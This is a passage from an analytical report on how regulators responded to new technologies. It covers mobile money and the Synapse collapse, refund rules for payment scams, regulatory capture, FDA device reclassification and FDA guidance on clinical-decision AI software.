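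By 2014, households that had gained more M-Pesa agents nearby were less likely to be living on under $1.25 a day per person. Extrapolating from this, Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty. They also estimated that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main occupation. The effects were largest in households headed by women, where gaining six agents rather than none was associated with 18.5% higher consumption per person and a rate of extreme poverty 9.2 percentage points lower.

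These estimates are uncertain. The researchers dropped Nairobi after 2011 and lost touch with 35% of the households elsewhere, so the final survey covered only 1,608 households. When they looked at consumption growth instead of the 2014 level, they found a gain only among households headed by women. pgubb also stresses in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* that the study is observational, so its causal claim depends on the assumption about where agents opened. M-Pesa plausibly reduced poverty, especially for women, but the figure of 194,000 could be far from the true number. Even a much smaller benefit would count in favour of the central bank's decision not to wait for parliament.

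### PayPal and the state licences

PayPal had raised the same legal question in the United States a few years earlier. Its customers could keep a balance and send money by email, which looked much like having a bank account. In early 2002 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, advised that PayPal was not a bank for its purposes. New York's banking department first thought that parts of the business were illegal banking, but in June it accepted the model PayPal was then using and told the company to get a money transmitter licence.

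States had designed these licences for companies such as Western Union, which take money in one place and pay it out in another. A licensed company typically has to post a bond, keep a minimum net worth and hold safe assets that cover what it owes customers. It does not have to meet a bank's capital requirements, and federal bank regulators do not routinely examine it. Like an online doctor, a payment company needs a licence from almost every state where it has customers.

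State money transmitter licensing was a reasonable fit for PayPal in 2002, since PayPal did not lend out customers' balances. But the states had assumed that money would stay with a transmitter for a few days at most, and many people came to leave theirs in an app for months. If a licensed transmitter fails, its customers depend on its safe assets and its bond, because deposit insurance does not cover the failure. By 2021, 46.4% of American households were using online payment services from companies other than banks, according to a survey quoted in the FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024).

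### Two versions of one scam

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a federal law from 1978, protects customers when someone else moves their money without permission. Its implementing rule, Regulation E, applies to banks and, since 2019, expressly to many payment app balances. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by someone other than the customer, without authority and without benefit to the customer.

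Suppose a man phones a woman, pretends to be from her bank's fraud department and says a thief has got into her account. In one version, he persuades her to read out the security code the bank has just texted her. He uses it to log in and sends himself $1,000. The transfer is unauthorised because he made it, even though she gave him the code. If she reports it promptly, the bank must refund all or nearly all of the money.

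In the other version, he tells her to protect her money by moving it to a "safe" account, and she sends the $1,000 herself. The transfer is authorised because she made it, so Regulation E gives her no right to a refund, even though he told much the same lie and took the same amount.

The distinction made more sense in 1978, when the typical electronic fraud involved a stolen bank card. A criminal could also trick someone into handing over cash or posting a cheque, but these were slower and often gave the victim time to reconsider. Instant payments removed the delay. (Payments made by AI agents strain the distinction further, since the customer may have authorised the agent but not the payment.)

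Zelle, the main American instant payment network among banks, belongs to a company owned by seven large banks. Since 2023 Zelle has required its member banks to refund victims of some impostor scams, but it decides which scams qualify. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, sued Zelle's operator and three of the banks, alleging that the banks' customers had lost more than $870 million to fraud over seven years. The CFPB dropped the case in March 2025, after a change of leadership, so no court ruled on the claims.

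### Britain's refund rule

In Britain, the woman who sent the money herself would normally get it back. Since October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and payment companies to reimburse people who are tricked into sending money to another British account. The victim's bank must usually pay within five working days. It may deduct up to £100, except from vulnerable customers, and may refuse customers who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. It then recovers half the refund from the company that received the money.

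That split matters because the receiving bank is often best placed to stop the fraud, but before the rule it lost little by missing it. The receiving bank opened the account the criminal used, and it can see when a new account receives several large payments and is emptied within minutes.

The regulator had planned to cover losses of up to £415,000 but cut the limit to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect. Payment companies had argued that the higher limit could ruin smaller firms. The regulator calculated that the lower limit would still cover over 99% of cases and about 90% of the money lost. The rule does not cover payments abroad or transfers to the victim's own account at another firm, such as a cryptocurrency exchange, from which a criminal then takes the money.

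In the first nine months, companies returned £112 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covered. In 2023, under an earlier voluntary scheme, victims recovered about two thirds of their losses. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different kinds of case, but the rule has clearly made refunds more reliable. Under the voluntary scheme, refunds depended heavily on which bank the victim used.

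The early figures do not support the banks' warning that customers would become careless if they expected refunds. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 8% fewer cases of this kind of fraud in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. But total losses rose 12% to £257.5 million, partly because of investment scams, so the rule has not yet made the fraud less profitable. In October 2024, banks also gained the power to hold suspicious payments for longer, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the refunds.

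### How Synapse lost track of the money

A customer can also lose money without a crime, if nobody can work out which money is hers. This happened at Synapse, a Californian company founded in 2014 that connected about 100 financial apps to banks. The apps could then offer accounts and cards without becoming banks, and small banks could collect deposits from across the country. Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024, and within weeks more than 100,000 people had lost access to their money. The trade publication Banking Dive reported that about 85,000 of them were customers of one app, Yotta.

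The table follows a customer's money from the app to the bank.

| Link | Its role | Who could examine it |
|---|---|---|
| The app, such as Yotta | Signed up customers and showed them their balances | No routine federal examiner, though the FTC and CFPB could act against deception |
| Synapse | Kept the ledger of what each customer owned, and instructed the banks | No regulator of its own, though bank regulators could examine it as a bank contractor |
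| Synapse Brokerage, a subsidiary | Placed customers' money at the banks under a later programme | The SEC and the brokers' self-regulatory body |
| Evolve | Held pooled money and processed payments | The Federal Reserve and Arkansas |
| Lineage | Held pooled money and processed payments | The FDIC and Tennessee |
| AMG National Trust and American Bank | Held pooled money; American Bank also issued cards | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks |

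Most of the customers had no bank account in their own names. Each bank held their money in large pooled accounts, labelled as being for the benefit of customers of Synapse or its subsidiary, and relied on Synapse's ledger to show how much belonged to each customer. M-Pesa also combined a pooled account with a separate ledger, but Safaricom ran one ledger for one service, checked it daily against the trust account and reported to one central bank.

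*Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024) explains why Synapse's records were much harder to check. The court had put Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, in charge of the bankrupt company. She found that customers' deposits could go into one bank while their withdrawals came out of another. If Evolve paid out $100 that Lineage was holding, the two banks had to settle later, and in May 2024 some of those settlements stopped. Synapse Brokerage had also moved about $650 million out of Evolve over several months, and some of that money then moved again between the banks.

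Synapse and its subsidiary used the same database, so the banks could not easily tell which company a balance belonged to. The ledger also contained negative balances, which Synapse had assigned to some banks but not others. The banks needed people who understood the system, but Synapse ran out of money and dismissed its last employees on May 24. McWilliams could not afford to rehire them or pay forensic accountants.

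By June 6 the banks had found about $180 million of the $265 million that records showed customers were owed, a shortfall of $85 million. Later counts raised the money held to about $219 million but also raised the amount owed, and the estimated shortfall remained between $65 million and $95 million, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. Nobody has publicly established where the missing money went, or whether all of it ever existed outside the ledger.

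There had been warnings. Synapse's audit committee hired the consultancy Kroll to reconcile the ledgers in 2023. Lineage said it discovered that autumn that Synapse had moved about $60 million of customers' money into a reserve account that secured Synapse's own obligations. In January 2024 the FDIC issued an order over Lineage's management of its financial technology partners. But each regulator mainly saw the bank or broker it supervised, and none was responsible for adding up the balances at all of them and comparing the total with the ledger, which was the only way to find the error.

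The consequences were severe for people who used these apps for their wages. McWilliams told federal regulators that "many end-users are unable to pay for basic living expenses and food", according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. The banks eventually paid out most of what they held, but unevenly. In late 2024 Yotta told CNBC that 13,725 of its customers were being offered $11.8 million of the $64.9 million they had deposited.

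### What deposit insurance did not cover

Many of the apps had advertised that customers' money was FDIC-insured. This was misleading, because the FDIC pays only when an insured bank fails. Synapse was an intermediary between customers and their banks, not a bank itself, and all four banks stayed open when it went bankrupt.

Even if a bank had failed, deposit insurance might not have reimbursed Synapse's customers quickly, because they lacked the necessary records. The FDIC can insure each person in a pooled account for up to $250,000, as though she had deposited the money herself, but only if records show who she is and how much she owns.

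The CFPB provided some help. In August 2025 it filed a complaint against Synapse for failing to keep adequate records, and the court entered an agreed judgment in September. CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* puts the penalty at $1. Even a symbolic penalty gives victims access to a fund that the CFPB fills with fines from other companies. The CFPB then set aside $46 million, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*. That is about half to three quarters of the $60 million to $90 million that the CFPB estimated was missing. A lawyer quoted by Banking Dive thought customers would have received nothing from the bankruptcy itself.

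The FDIC had proposed a more direct remedy in September 2024. A bank that held pooled accounts used for payments would have to record each owner and their balance in a standard electronic format. It could leave the record-keeping to a contractor such as Synapse only if the bank had continuous access to the records, even if the contractor went bankrupt, and an independent party periodically checked them. The bank would also have to reconcile the records daily, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes new recordkeeping requirements for bank-fintech partnerships* (2024). Much of this resembles what Kenya's central bank had obtained from Safaricom in 2007.

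The FDIC's board backed the proposal unanimously, though Travis Hill, then its vice chairman, pointed out that it applied to banks of any size (Davis Polk, 2024). His concern was sensible, because a bank with a few hundred such customers might find the new system too expensive. Hill now leads the FDIC, which appears not to have finalised the proposal by early December 2026. The agency's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, written in late 2025, also leaves it out of the main rules planned for the coming year. The FDIC may not have abandoned the proposal, but more than two years after Synapse collapsed, banks still have no specific federal duty of this kind.

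The FDIC has instead dealt with individual banks, and it reached another consent order with Lineage in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026). Customers remain confused. Ryan's *The 'FDIC illusion'* (2026) reports that people trust payment companies as much as banks, although the companies do not offer the same protection.

### Supervision of the largest apps

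The CFPB also tried to supervise payment apps as it does large banks. It could already sue an app that broke consumer law, but it had no general power to send in examiners to look for problems first. Congress had allowed it to supervise the "larger participants" in a market if it first defined them by rule. The CFPB did this for payment apps in November 2024, 14 years after Congress granted the power and long after PayPal and Venmo had become widely known.

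The rule covered nonbank companies that handled more than 50 million consumer payments a year. The CFPB had first proposed a threshold of five million, which would have covered about 17 companies. The higher threshold covered only seven, but they handled about 98% of the consumer payments made through nonbank companies. The rule let examiners check whether the companies followed existing law in areas such as privacy, disputed payments and the sudden closure of accounts, but it created no new duties towards customers.

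The rule took effect on January 9, 2025, and lasted four months. The Senate voted 51–47 to repeal it in March, the House voted 219–211 in April, and President Trump signed the repeal on May 9. Congress used a procedure that also bars the CFPB from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law permits it. The CFPB can still sue, but a lawsuit usually starts after many customers have complained. In January 2025, the CFPB ordered Block, the owner of Cash App, to pay up to $120 million in refunds and a $55 million penalty over its handling of fraud.

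Supporters of the repeal argued that the states already supervised these companies and that the CFPB had not shown enough harm to justify adding federal supervision. The first argument has some force for money transmission, since state examiners check whether a company can pay what it owes. It is weaker for disputed payments and privacy, which the licences are not mainly meant to address. The rule would probably not have prevented the Synapse collapse, because it applied only to companies that provided payment apps to consumers on a very large scale.

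### What banks and technology firms lobbied for

Banks and technology companies have both asked for rules that would bind their competitors. Kenya's banks wanted the central bank to restrain M-Pesa. American bank groups generally favoured federal supervision of payment apps but opposed proposals to make banks refund customers who had been tricked into sending money. Technology groups opposed the supervision, and two of them, NetChoice and TechNet, sued to block the supervision rule in January 2025.

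Kenya's banks failed to stop M-Pesa, but Safaricom, which ran the service, had advantages too. The Kenyan state owned most of the company when the central bank approved M-Pesa, and a rival operator, Zain, complained of favouritism when its own application took longer. The state's stake is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that Safaricom had captured the regulator. The central bank had a clear public reason to support the service, which was to reach people without bank accounts. It later moved to let banks use agents too, which addressed their strongest complaint without weakening M-Pesa.

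The American repeal comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition. Congress had stated the public interest in 2010 when it authorised this kind of supervision, the repeal moved policy away from that interest, and the industry openly sought that result. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the repeal. Republicans had opposed the CFPB since its creation and repealed rules from several other agencies by the same procedure that spring, so they might well have voted the same way without pressure from payment companies.

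Since then Congress has made it easier for banks to take deposits through intermediaries. A housing law passed in summer 2026 lets eligible banks exclude some custodial deposits from the "brokered" category, which regulators treat as riskier because the money may leave quickly. *How the housing bill quietly helps out fintech, crypto* (Williams, 2026) reported that financial technology companies might gain the most from the provision. The FDIC proposed rules to implement it on November 17, less than five months later, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026). The Federal Reserve is also preparing to give such companies limited accounts, which would remove the partner bank from part of the chain. Critics quoted in Law360's *Fed's 'Skinny' Accounts Need Failure Safeguards, Critics Say* want the Fed to decide first what happens when a company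 with one of these accounts fails.

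## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

Kenya passed a payments law four years after M-Pesa opened. In the United States, the first federal rule for supervising payment apps came 22 years after New York decided to license PayPal, and Congress repealed the rule within six months. Because results varied this much within a single case, any scoring is a simplification.

The table measures each delay from mass use of the product to the first binding rule written for it. It excludes rules that already applied, such as the FDA's rules for blood pressure cuffs. The last column applies Carpenter and Moss's test.

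| Case | Delay | Covered, and left out | Regulator's use of data | Measured outcome | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones at the wheel | Rule came 6 years early | Drivers, but not phone makers | Yearly counts, no change of rule | Share of drivers handling a phone doubled from 2015 to 2024 | None shown |
| Health data outside HIPAA | Rule came 4 years early | Notice of unauthorised sharing, but not collection or internal use | Little | 19 of 24 medicines apps shared data; harm unknown | None shown |
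| Ride-hailing | 1 year | Insurance and driver checks, but not the number of cars or drivers' pay, except in New York | Good in New York, poor in California | Probably fewer drink-driving deaths; more congestion | Taxi owners, weak at most; later the apps, in state legislatures |
| Payment apps | 2 years (Kenya) | Customers' money in Kenya; American rules left out many scams and pooled accounts | Monthly figures in Kenya | Probably less poverty in Kenya; $60–90 million missing at Synapse | Unproven, in the American repeal |
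| Blood pressure apps | 2½ years | Apps that replace a cuff, but not lifestyle software | Pilot abandoned | One app missed 77.5% of high readings in a small test; harm unknown | Plausible but unproven, by an entrant |
| Share trading | 4 years | Brokers and trading systems, but not app design | Good for trading systems, poor for apps | Losses after rushes into small companies; average customer did no worse | None shown |
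| Online prescribing | Nearly 7 years | Clinicians, but not platforms | Little | Remote opioid care about as safe as clinics; 37 million pills from Done | Texas board, weak, by established doctors |

The regulators did worst on the third measure. Few, if any, in the seven cases revised a binding rule because their own figures showed it was failing. New York used trip records to design its pay floor, and the SEC tied trading systems' duties to their share of trading, but both were writing new rules. California changed its insurance rule after a child's death, and the FDA relaxed its wellness policy without citing a study.

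### Where the clock starts

The next table shows each delay alongside one counted from an earlier event. The 1994 date for share trading refers to the Nasdaq price scandal, because the public never used Instinet directly.

| Case | Mass use | Binding rule | Delay in years | Earlier starting point | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones at the wheel | 2007 | 2001 | −6 | First iPhone, 2007 | −6 |
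| Health data | 2013 | 2009 | −4 | First iPhone, 2007 | 2 |
| Ride-hailing | 2012 | 2013 | 1 | UberCab, 2010 | 3 |
| Payment apps (Kenya) | 2009 | 2011 | 2 | M-Pesa's launch, 2007 | 4 |
| Blood pressure apps | 2014 | 2016 | 2½ | First iPhone, 2007 | 9½ |
| Share trading | 1994 | 1998 | 4 | Instinet, early 1970s | Over 25 |
| Online prescribing | 2020 | 2026 | Nearly 7 | Act of Congress, 2008 | 18 |

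The earlier dates lengthen most of the delays, some of them enormously, but hardly change the order. Only the two slowest cases swap places.

The choice of which rule to count matters much more. Health data ranks second because of a rule that the FTC did not enforce until 2023, ten years after health apps became common. If we counted to 2023 instead, health data would rank last. Drivers' phones rank first because of bans on drivers using them, but no American regulator has made a binding rule on the design of the phones in the 19 years since the first iPhone. Someone could therefore honestly use the same seven cases to argue that regulators are quick or that they are slow.

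### Why some regulators were quick

Drafting time explains little of the difference. The 16 federal rules that GAO examined in 2009 took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. California took nine months to finish its ride-hailing rule, the FTC took 11 to finish its amended breach rule, and the SEC took 19 to finish its rule for trading systems. The DEA went more than 16 years without proposing a registration for online prescribers, but once it had proposed one, it needed only 23 months to finish the rule.

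In the seven cases, most of the delay came before the regulator had published a draft, so a comparison needs to explain what let some regulators start early. Some agencies are also slow to draft rules. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median Medicare rule at just over a year, while four workplace safety rules took a decade on average.

Differences in what gave regulators jurisdiction explain much of why some started earlier than others. They tended to start early when their jurisdiction depended on the activity itself. Uber could call itself a software company, but it was visibly arranging rides for money, so the California commission could act without a new statute. States could ban phone calls at the wheel because they already regulated driving. New York's banking department took only months to fit PayPal into its licences for moving money.

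Other triggers depend on facts that a company can control or a new product can avoid. The FDA's trigger is the maker's intended use, so WHOOP could argue for a year about what its blood pressure reading was for. HIPAA's trigger is who holds the data, so patients took their data outside the law by typing it into an app. NHTSA's trigger is a physical product, so the agency argued in a footnote that a phone might be vehicle equipment. Phone use while driving is the most useful comparison because the states and NHTSA faced the same harm with different triggers. The states, which regulate driving, acted before smartphones existed, while NHTSA, which regulates equipment, has yet to finish its voluntary guidelines for phones.

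Three cases fit this explanation badly. Prescribing is an activity, and the DEA's power over it was never in doubt, yet the DEA was the slowest agency to act. Matching buyers with sellers is also an activity, but the SEC left Instinet alone for about 25 years. In Kenya, the banking trigger did not apply to M-Pesa, but the central bank still set conditions within months because Safaricom wanted its approval. A trigger based on activity therefore allows a regulator to act early but does not require it to. Something must also push the regulator to act, as the Nasdaq scandal pushed the SEC.

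Activity triggers also leave nobody responsible for looking at the firm as a whole. Financial regulators rely on them heavily, requiring a provider to hold a licence for each line of business (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, *Regulating big techs in finance*, 2021). *Fintech regulation* (2021), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues for relying more on "entity-based" rules, which bind a company because of what it is, and for applying them to large technology companies. Such rules would help with a company like Apple, but not with a small intermediary like Synapse.

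### Four kinds of gap

In some cases no regulator had the power to act, and only a legislature can close the gap. HIPAA does not cover apps that patients download for themselves, and Regulation E does not entitle Americans to a refund if they themselves send money to a fraudster.

Regulators' failure to use the powers they had did at least as much damage. Companies ignored the FTC's breach rule, the FDA's clearance requirement and the SEC's record-keeping rules while all three were in force. New legislation is a poor remedy for this, because agencies may not act on it either. Congress gave the DEA a one-year deadline in 2018, and the agency missed it by seven years.

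A third kind of gap appears when several firms share a service. With Synapse, Done and Uber, the regulator had legal authority over one firm or person, but another made the decision that mattered. In the Synapse case, each regulator could do its own job properly while customers' money went missing between the banks. The DEA registers clinicians, but Done's executives designed the automatic refills. Uber's permit in California belonged to a subsidiary with no employees.

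Finally, the company best placed to prevent the harm may be outside the regulated sector. Transport law doesn't require Apple and Google to turn on a driving mode by default, and the FDA's guidance doesn't require them to remove a dangerous medical app. One product can also fall into several gaps. HIPAA didn't cover GoodRx's customer lists. The FTC's rule did, but the agency had neglected it, and the lists ended up with an advertising company that no health regulator supervises.

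### Incumbents, entrants and other explanations

Established businesses usually tried to extend an old requirement to their new rivals. Texas doctors wanted a physical examination, Los Angeles cab companies wanted city permits, and Kenyan banks wanted M-Pesa to be regulated as they were. All three lost. The new companies sought lighter regulation, and in the United States they usually got it.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call pressure to weaken or remove rules "corrosive capture" and think it is now considerably more common than attempts to build barriers against competitors. The seven cases are consistent with this, though corrosive capture is harder to prove because a rule that was never written leaves no text or vote to examine.

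*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes Uber's success as "challenger capture". The company first ignored the taxi rules while they were still in force, then secured separate rules on terms it could accept. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) lists such companies' tactics, including working in legal grey areas, growing "too big to ban" and mobilising users.

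The last of these partly explains why the incumbents lost. Passengers are numerous but hard to organise, and an app can reach all of them at once with a request to write to the council. *Uber Über Regulation* found that regulators had approved ride-hailing in 31 of the 40 largest American cities. Taxi interests limited its acceptance only somewhat.

Popular support complicates the charge of capture, because regulators are supposed to respond to the public. Collier and colleagues point out that customers and drivers had no independent voice and depended on Uber to speak for them. This worked for passengers who wanted cheap rides, but it worked badly for drivers, because they wanted higher pay and the company's interests conflicted with theirs. Drivers had to go to court instead.

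How much capture matters also depends on how good the rule was before capture. In Moss and Carpenter's inequality, *B* is a rule's benefits, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having. A rule is worth having if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*. Capture is strong if it reverses this, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, and weak otherwise. Medical licensing has a large *B* because it protects patients from incompetent doctors, so the Texas board could bend its rules a good deal before the public would have been better off without it.

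Industry can also get its way without capturing the regulator. The regulator may be short of staff, as the FTC was when it left imitators of Instant Blood Pressure alone. Courts may limit its powers, as they did with the FCC, or an elected government may want fewer rules. It helps to check whether unrelated industries got the same treatment. The 2017 freeze on NHTSA's phone guidelines and the withdrawal of the SEC's proposal on trading apps are weak evidence of industry influence, because the same actions also stopped unrelated rules.

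Moss and Carpenter cite work on mine safety in which political appointees changed enforcement beyond any effect the industry had. They also revisit the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more spectrum to broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers supported that decision, as did the existing stations, which scholars had blamed for it. National politics made a similar difference to ride-hailing. *Regulating Uber* compares the United States, Germany and Sweden, which responded to the company very differently because the conflict centred on different issues in each country.

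### Attempts to measure influence

Some economists have looked for capture in the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. An official who wants a job in industry might go easy on a future employer, or might be tough to show her skill. Chicago Booth's *Should we stop the revolving door* describes evidence for both. American patent examiners granted 10% to 16% more patents to companies that later hired them. SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had been more aggressive than their colleagues, but they may have chosen cases that were easier to win.

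*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies a federal law that bars officials paid above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) from contacting their old agency on its business for a year after leaving. The restriction makes them less valuable to an employer. In 33 agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC, unusually many people earned just under the threshold, and those approaching it accepted fewer promotions. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the clustering there began in 2014. SEC lawyers above the threshold then brought more enforcement actions, which suggests that the hope of an outside job had been softening their work. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of leavers with stayers, because the change in incentive came from the law rather than from the lawyers' own choices.

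The effect of the revolving door probably differs between regulators. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) counts the former officials among 6,430 directors and executives of America's largest listed companies. Of these, 65 came from the Federal Reserve, 13 from the SEC and few or none from the FTC. The count omits law firms, lobbying firms and startups, where many former regulators go.

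Companies might also sway a regulator by supplying most of its information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 substantial comments that people and organisations sent to 40 federal consultations on AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little sign that industry dominates through public comments alone. Companies may still have influence through private contact, which is harder to study. WHOOP's appeal to the health secretary, for example, would not have appeared in a collection of public comments.

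### When delay is right

Regulators sometimes had good reason to wait. The FDA was right not to review calorie-counting apps, and if Kenya's central bank had insisted on a banking licence in 2007, M-Pesa might never have launched. A rule based on early guesses can entrench the wrong firms, as the first American telephone rules did.

But waiting is useful only if the regulator learns something in the meantime and the harm is small or reversible. Kenya's central bank met both conditions with its monthly figures and trust account, while the DEA's waiver met neither. Cortez adds that an agency worried about acting too soon can experiment with a rule's timing or enforcement.

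A related argument is that regulators should relax old rules as they learn more. The best evidence comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025). The FDA's Class III medical devices generally need clinical evidence, while Class I devices usually need only registration. Class II, which includes blood pressure cuffs, falls between them. Rogers studied 12 types of device that the FDA had moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, such as everyday soft contact lenses, and 56 that it had moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing.

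He compared each type of device, before and after the change, with three groups: types with similar figures over the previous five years, types that treat similar conditions, and types whose rules the FDA relaxed only later. He prefers the first comparison. Each group could mislead in a different way, so the results are more reassuring when all three agree.

They agree that innovation rose after devices moved from Class III to Class II. Patent filings and new device submissions increased by 140% to 337%, depending on the measure and the comparison, and small and inexperienced firms gained most. Moves from Class II to Class I had weaker effects on patents, and these effects were not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. But the price of related outpatient procedures fell by about a third.

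Rogers's safety results are more mixed than his summary that severe events did not increase. After device types moved from Class III to Class II, hospitalisations rose by about three a year per type in the preferred comparison, from an average of one every four years. The other two comparisons gave similar but statistically uncertain increases. Some of the rise may reflect wider use of the devices, which Rogers could not measure for most of these types. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% relative to what he would otherwise have expected.

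Rogers attributes that improvement mainly to lawsuits. FDA clearance used to give a manufacturer some protection in court, and a move to Class I removed it. Large companies, which had the most to lose, improved safety most, while small ones could escape big claims through bankruptcy. When the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices in 2015, after that protection had gone, safety did not change. Rogers also estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II no longer makes it more dangerous once the type has been around for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the estimate is about 63 years.

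Little of this carries over to health apps. Smartphone apps are less than 20 years old, which is well short of either threshold. Aura could not pay a judgment of $600,000, so the fear of lawsuits would hardly have restrained it. A person whom an app falsely reassures may also never connect her stroke with the app, in which case she won't sue or report the injury. Rogers suggests requiring small manufacturers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their products. That might suit app developers better than his age thresholds.

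His estimates are also still changing. A version from February 2023, summarised by the Cato Institute, found that procedure prices fell by 40% after devices moved from Class III to Class II. The 2025 version, which uses different price data, finds no clear change. The FDA chose devices for lighter regulation partly because of their good safety records, so the results apply to the safer devices in each class.

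### Hindsight and selection

A fair judgment of a regulator uses only what it could have known at the time. If the commercial bank holding M-Pesa's trust money had failed in 2008, the central bank's letter of no objection would now look reckless, but the central bank should still be judged on what it could have known when it sent the letter. Several of the failures still count as failures by this standard. The FDA had already put apps like Instant Blood Pressure in its top tier, Congress had told the FTC in 2009 to protect health records outside HIPAA, and the SEC had learned about the risk of private messages from a trading scandal. California's hope that ride-hailing would reduce congestion was reasonable in 2013. Its mistake was to keep the companies' reports confidential, which made it harder to check whether congestion was falling.

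The choice of cases is also misleading because Uber's defeats outside the United States attract less attention. Uber looks almost unstoppable in the American record, but *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy* describes its failure to get the Netherlands to legalise UberPop, its service with unlicensed drivers.

The explanation of speed has the same weakness, since it comes from the seven cases it is supposed to explain, and three of them fit it badly. A proper test would take a different set of products, use each regulator's trigger to predict how long it would wait before acting, and only then look up the dates.

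## How the same regulators are treating AI

AI is a rough version of that test, although nobody recorded the predictions in advance. Software that drives a car is plainly part of a vehicle, so transport regulators should act early. A chatbot that answers medical questions is a device only if its maker intends a medical use, so health regulators should act late. Bank regulators supervise whole firms and can ask about any tool a bank uses, so they should also act early. Transport and health regulators have followed this pattern. American bank regulators have asked many questions about AI, but their publications on generative AI do not bind banks.

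| Use of AI | Binding | Not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Software that advises doctors | Device law, unless the software meets four statutory criteria | The FDA's reading of those criteria |
| General chatbots that give medical advice | Device law if the maker intends a medical use; some state laws on AI therapy | The FDA's policy of leaving alone products that simply provide information |
| Driverless cars | Federal crash reporting, state permits, Britain's 2024 Act | Federal advice on safety self-assessments |
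| AI agents in American banks | Older duties, such as fair lending law | A framework for examiners |
| AI in British finance | Older duties towards customers | Regulators' explanations of how those duties apply |

### Software that advises doctors

Suppose a doctor asks a program which antibiotic to give a patient with pneumonia. Under the Cures Act of 2016, the program is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

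- it does not analyse medical images or signals, so it cannot read the chest X-ray itself;
- it works from medical information, such as the patient's record and published treatment guidelines;
- it makes recommendations to a health care professional, not to the patient;
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the program.

The FDA published a new interpretation of these criteria on January 6, 2026, the same day as its general wellness guidance. In 2022 it had held that a program that recommended one treatment instead of a list of options failed the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 version added conditions not in the statute. They had a point, since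 the statute does not require a program to offer several options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements against a program that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* points out that this is enforcement discretion in non-binding guidance. The agency also skipped public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The next day, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

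The FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, but its text never mentions AI. The omission matters most for the fourth criterion. A language model can give reasons and references for its advice, and a doctor can check the references. But the reasons may not be what produced the advice, so it is unclear whether she has reviewed its real basis. The maker decides first whether its product is exempt, because an exempt product needs no application. The criterion also concerns what the software is meant to let a doctor review, and a hurried doctor may approve whatever appears on the screen, much as Done's clinicians signed automatic refill requests.

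### The argument that AI is not a device

In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2026), Kim argues that the FDA went wrong much earlier. Congress wrote the device law in 1976 for physical objects. In the late 1980s the FDA extended it to software, which Kim compares to classing methods of peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. The agency then treated AI as a kind of software. Kim thinks this was a second mistake, because conventional software follows instructions that somebody wrote, while a machine-learned model consists of statistical relationships drawn from data.

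Kim's practical complaint is about clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, 96% of them by this route, and yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024. Kim argues that two models can do the same job and still fail on different patients, so equivalence to an older product is poor evidence of safety. He also objects that the FDA has shifted its attention from testing before sale to monitoring afterwards, which it has not done well in the past.

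The 96% figure is less striking than it looks, because by Kim's own count roughly four fifths of all recently authorised devices took the same route, and makers who use it often have to submit test results. His point about equivalence is stronger and would hold whatever the law called the product.

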